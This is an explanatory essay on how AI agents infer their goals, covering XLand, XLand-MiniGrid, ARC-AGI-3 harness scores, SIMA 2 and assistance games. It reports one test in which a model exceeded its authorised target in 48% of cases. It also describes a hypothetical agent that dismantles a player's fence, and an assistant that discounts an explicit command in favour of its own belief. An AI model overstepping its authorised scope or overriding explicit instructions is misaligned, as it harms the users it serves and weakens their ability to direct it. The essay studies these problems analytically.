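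| Possible goal | Put the cube down, stand beside it and look away | Look at the cube from three metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the black cube | No reward | No reward |
| Be near the black cube | Reward | No reward |
| See the black cube | No reward | Reward |
| Keep the black cube away from the yellow sphere | Reward | Reward |

AdA may get some of this evidence without a separate test. If it saw the cube for a few seconds before lifting it and earned no reward in that time, the goal can't be to see the cube.

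More of the same experience doesn't help. Let $g(s) = 1$ if goal $g$ holds in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. After states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(g \mid s_{1:n}, r_{1:n}) \;\propto\; p(g) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(s_i) = r_i\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the goal predicts the reward correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Two goals that agree in every state so far keep their original odds, even if the agent holds the cube for a thousand steps.

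The agent also has little reason to experiment, because holding the cube earns reward under all four goals and putting it down may lose reward. The ambiguity matters when circumstances change, for example when the cube lies at the bottom of a pit. An agent that has settled on "see the black cube" would stop at the edge and look down, while one that has settled on "hold the black cube" would search for a way in. Their past rewards support both goals equally, so the choice depends on the prior they acquired in training.

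If an agent has learned to use a goal input, it knows which goal to pursue before its first step. The input can even distinguish between goals that the agent could not tell apart by experiment. In XLand, for example, the simulator computes the reward from the goal, so "hold the black cube" and "make the reward input read 1" are satisfied in exactly the same states among those the agent can reach.

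Hiding the rules as well makes the goal harder to find. If the goal object lies at the end of a long chain of rules, an agent that can't complete the chain gets no evidence that this object matters. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular problem of this kind in training, where an agent needs informative experience to identify its task but needs some competence to collect that experience.

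### XLand-MiniGrid

In their main experiments with XLand-MiniGrid, an open grid world modelled on XLand 2.0, Nikulin and colleagues hid both the goal and the rules because they wanted the agent to discover everything by exploring. Researchers who use the software can easily show the agent either one.

The agent sees only the part of the grid around it and can carry one object at a time. The environment has 14 kinds of goal. Some concern the agent, such as holding an object or standing next to it. Others concern two objects, such as having them on neighbouring tiles or one directly above the other.

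Several of these goals overlap. Suppose the agent puts a red circle to the left of a green circle and succeeds. The goal may be for the circles to be neighbours, or for the green one to be on the right. If the agent repeats this arrangement, it succeeds in every later trial under either goal and never has to find out which is correct.

Nikulin and colleagues tested their recurrent agents on 4,096 tasks, with 25 trials per task. The scores were far from optimal, particularly at the 20th percentile. On the most varied set of tasks, the agents still did poorly after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had.

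In another experiment, they trained agents on every kind of rule but only some kinds of goal, then tested them on the missing goals. The agents did much worse in testing than in training on every set of tasks. The simplest set has no chain of production rules to trigger, so there, at least, the difficulty must come from the unfamiliar goals. AdA never faced such a test, because almost all of its test goals were available in training.

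Nikulin and colleagues also trained an agent that was shown both the goal and the rules, using 65,536 tasks, and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved the simple tasks, though not optimally, but its 20th percentile score was close to zero, so full information was not enough for this agent to do well across the tasks. We can't tell from this experiment how much harder a hidden goal makes things, because the training method and tasks differed from those in the main experiments. Researchers could measure this by training the same agent under four conditions, with the goal shown or hidden and the rules shown or hidden. The condition with a visible goal and hidden rules would be the closest to AdA.

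Another approach uses the XLand-100B dataset, which comes from the same environment and contains the learning histories of agents on nearly 30,000 tasks, from their first failures to competent play. These histories show how behaviour changes as rewards come in, so a network trained to continue them could learn to infer goals from rewards.

### ARC-AGI-3

XLand-MiniGrid agents train on millions of tasks from the same generator that supplies their tests. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, is meant for systems without such preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games that give the player no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys, an undo button and a click, and must find out what these do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter, and the designers avoided words, numbers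 and conventions such as green for "go".

Language models do receive a short prompt stating that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. This goal input has almost no content, since it is the same for every game and doesn't define winning.

Each level a player completes gives it evidence about the goal, because a level ends when the player meets its win condition. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and a player who wins can look back at what changed just before the level ended. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, and the foundation used simulations to check that players could not expect to pass them by luck.

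To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes.

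Scores depend on how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among people who completed it, is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

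When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer scores from December.

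| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |

The two columns measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

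Memory accounts for much of the difference between harnesses. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score may therefore mean that a model failed to retain what it had worked out, much as AdA's recurrent variants failed to adapt without a better memory.

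### Winning without knowing the goal

A player can win a level without knowing the goal by searching until the game signals success. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built an untrained program that does this by exploring each game systematically and keeping track of the states it has reached. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels across six preview games, far more than the language models of the time.

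Exhaustive search uses many actions, so the scoring rule penalises it. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It could hardly have done that by trying everything, so this is good evidence that Astra infers the games' rules and goals.

The inferred goal may still differ from the designer's. Suppose the goal in every level of a game is to push a block onto a red tile, which is always the tile farthest from the start. A player who thinks the goal is to push the block onto the farthest tile will win just as efficiently. To expose the mistake, the designer would have to add a level where another tile is farthest. ARC-AGI-3's later levels may sometimes do this, but a score doesn't show which wrong hypotheses they rule out.

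Researchers could also ask players what they think the goal is before they win. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) does this by having people think aloud as they explore ARC-AGI-3 games. Their reports could reveal a wrong hypothesis that leads to the right moves. A language model's answers would be less conclusive, because its stated reasons may not determine its moves.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists "alignment" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires, alongside exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition. The games test alignment only in the sense that a player has to adopt the game's win condition as its own, and there is no user whose wishes could differ from that condition. ARC Prize notes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". A system that finds such goals efficiently has shown that it can form and test hypotheses about what counts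 as success. However, the end of a level confirms that the system has succeeded, and a person who gives it a vague instruction won't provide such a clear signal.

### Instructions that leave things unsaid

AdA's goals are exact conditions, but most people direct AI systems in ordinary language, which specifies goals less completely. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a DeepMind agent that follows ordinary-language instructions in virtual worlds such as video games.

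A player in a building game might tell such an agent, "Bring me some wood," when the nearest wood is the player's own fence. The player doesn't forbid using the fence, because they never thought of that possibility. They also don't say how much wood to bring or how soon. If a programmer turned the request into an XLand-style condition, "the player has wood", an agent could satisfy it by taking the fence apart.

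This is a misstated intention, like the one in Antimatter that AdA had no way to discover. An agent built on a language model has more information, since it has learned from human writing that people usually want to keep their fences. It can use the instruction, the surroundings and what it knows about people as evidence of what the player wants.

It is hard to measure how well current models do this. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier models at understanding what users intend. In one test, it checked whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and the result covers only one kind of boundary. Staying within an authorised target is also easier than recognising a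 limit nobody mentioned, such as the fence.

### Treating the goal as uncertain

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a formal model, now known as an assistance game, for agents that must infer their goal. A person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The agent tries to maximise a reward that it can't observe, so it has to treat what the person says and does as evidence of what the reward is.

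In the wood example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the player minds losing the fence. These invented values include a cost of 1 for interrupting the player with a question:

| Action | Player doesn't mind | Player minds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fence | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Cut down trees | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then do what the player prefers | 9 | 5 | 8.6 |

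The agent should ask. If it were certain that the player didn't mind, it would take the fence, which is worth 10, while asking is worth 9. Its uncertainty makes asking worthwhile, so no one has to add a separate rule that tells it to check. Under this proposal, an agent should also welcome correction as long as it has something to learn from it. With these numbers, it stops asking once it puts the chance that the player minds below about 1%.

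Critics, including Ryan Carey, object that this safeguard depends on how accurately the agent models the person. Suppose the agent asks about the fence and gets no reply. If it assumes that a player who minded would object 95% of the time, one silence reduces the probability that the player minds from 10% to about 0.6%. Taking the fence is then worth about 9.4, so the agent takes it. But the player may have been away from the keyboard. The agent reasoned correctly from a poor assumption, and the resulting confidence removed its incentive to ask again.

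A better model of the player would help. If the agent assigned a 50% chance to the player being away, the probability that the player minds would fall only to about 5.5%. Taking the fence would then be worth 4.5, so the agent would cut down trees instead. But designers can include such doubts only for the errors they think of. If the agent's hypotheses leave out what the person wants, the agent can become certain of a wrong goal even while treating every message as evidence.

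An assistance game can also make an agent harder to redirect. If AdA follows its goal input, its user can redirect it by changing that input, whereas an assistant treats a new instruction as evidence and weighs it against what it already believes. Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that the player wants to keep the fence, and the player says, "Use the fence." If it thinks that a player who wants to keep the fence would say this by mistake 1% of the time, and a player who doesn't mind losing it would say this half the time, it remains about 95% sure that the player wants to keep it. It leaves the fence standing, which protects a player who misspoke but frustrates one who meant it. A designer could make the agent treat explicit commands as almost never mistaken, but the agent would then be more likely to carry out mistaken ones.
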